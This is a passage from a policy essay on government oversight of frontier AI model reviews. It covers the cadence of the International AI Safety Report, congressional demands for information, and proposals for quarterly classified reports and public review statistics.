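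The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review written by around 100 experts for about 30 governments, has a similar problem. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In October and November 2025, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his team added two shorter "Key Updates". The team explained that a single yearly publication could not keep up with AI, which could change significantly within months or even weeks.

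One such change concerned biological weapons. The first edition noted that a leading company had raised its assessment of biological risk from low to medium. By the October update, several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Anthropic did this in May 2025, and the update described the change about five months later. People who read only the annual edition would have waited more than eight months to learn of it.

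These publications mostly gather evidence that is already public, and they come out far too slowly to warn anyone about a particular model. They are more useful to legislators, who need to understand a trend well enough to write a law that will still make sense in two years.

### What Congress, defenders and the public need

Defenders need information soonest and in the most detail. A hospital protecting its network needs to know which systems are vulnerable and what to do about them, but usually not the name of the AI model. Officials can warn it privately, whereas a public report would often arrive too late or give attackers the same information.

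Congress needs enough detail to oversee the agencies and has not been getting it. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it limits access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without explanation.

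Companies' own disclosures are a poor substitute for government reporting. In September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described incidents involving their models, ten representatives from both parties wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). They cited OpenAI's delay in noticing the Hugging Face break-in.

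The America First Policy Institute proposes that CAISI send a quarterly report on AI development and international competition, with a classified annex, to senior security officials and the leaders of the congressional committees on intelligence and China. A fixed schedule is sensible here because the same readers could compare one quarter with the next, and an urgent finding could still go to them within days. The main difficulty is that CAISI's staff of 20 to 30 would have to write four such reports a year while continuing to test models.

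The public can wait longer and needs less detail, but it has a stake in whether the government uses its influence over AI companies fairly. De Mooy proposes annual unclassified statistics showing how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would get unclassified summaries. The government would have to promptly announce any restriction that resulted from a review and give its reasons. Officials could classify technical findings, but not the fact that a review had happened, its length or its outcome.

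With so few frontier developers, some people could guess which company a statistic referred to. That seems a minor drawback, since model release dates are public and journalists reported most of the summer's negotiations. The statistics would show whether reviews were getting longer and whether they kept to a 30-day limit, without revealing anything about how to attack a power station.

The prompt notice is the more important half of the proposal because a yearly table would not help a company whose product the government had just restricted, or that company's customers. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, even a one-paragraph published reason would have let outside experts check the claim within a day or two.

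De Mooy also suggests what should happen if agencies don't report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any extensions. If they kept missing reports, the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it. An agency's failure to publish its statistics could therefore end a testing programme that the country needs. It would be safer to start with an inspector general who can demand the missing figures.
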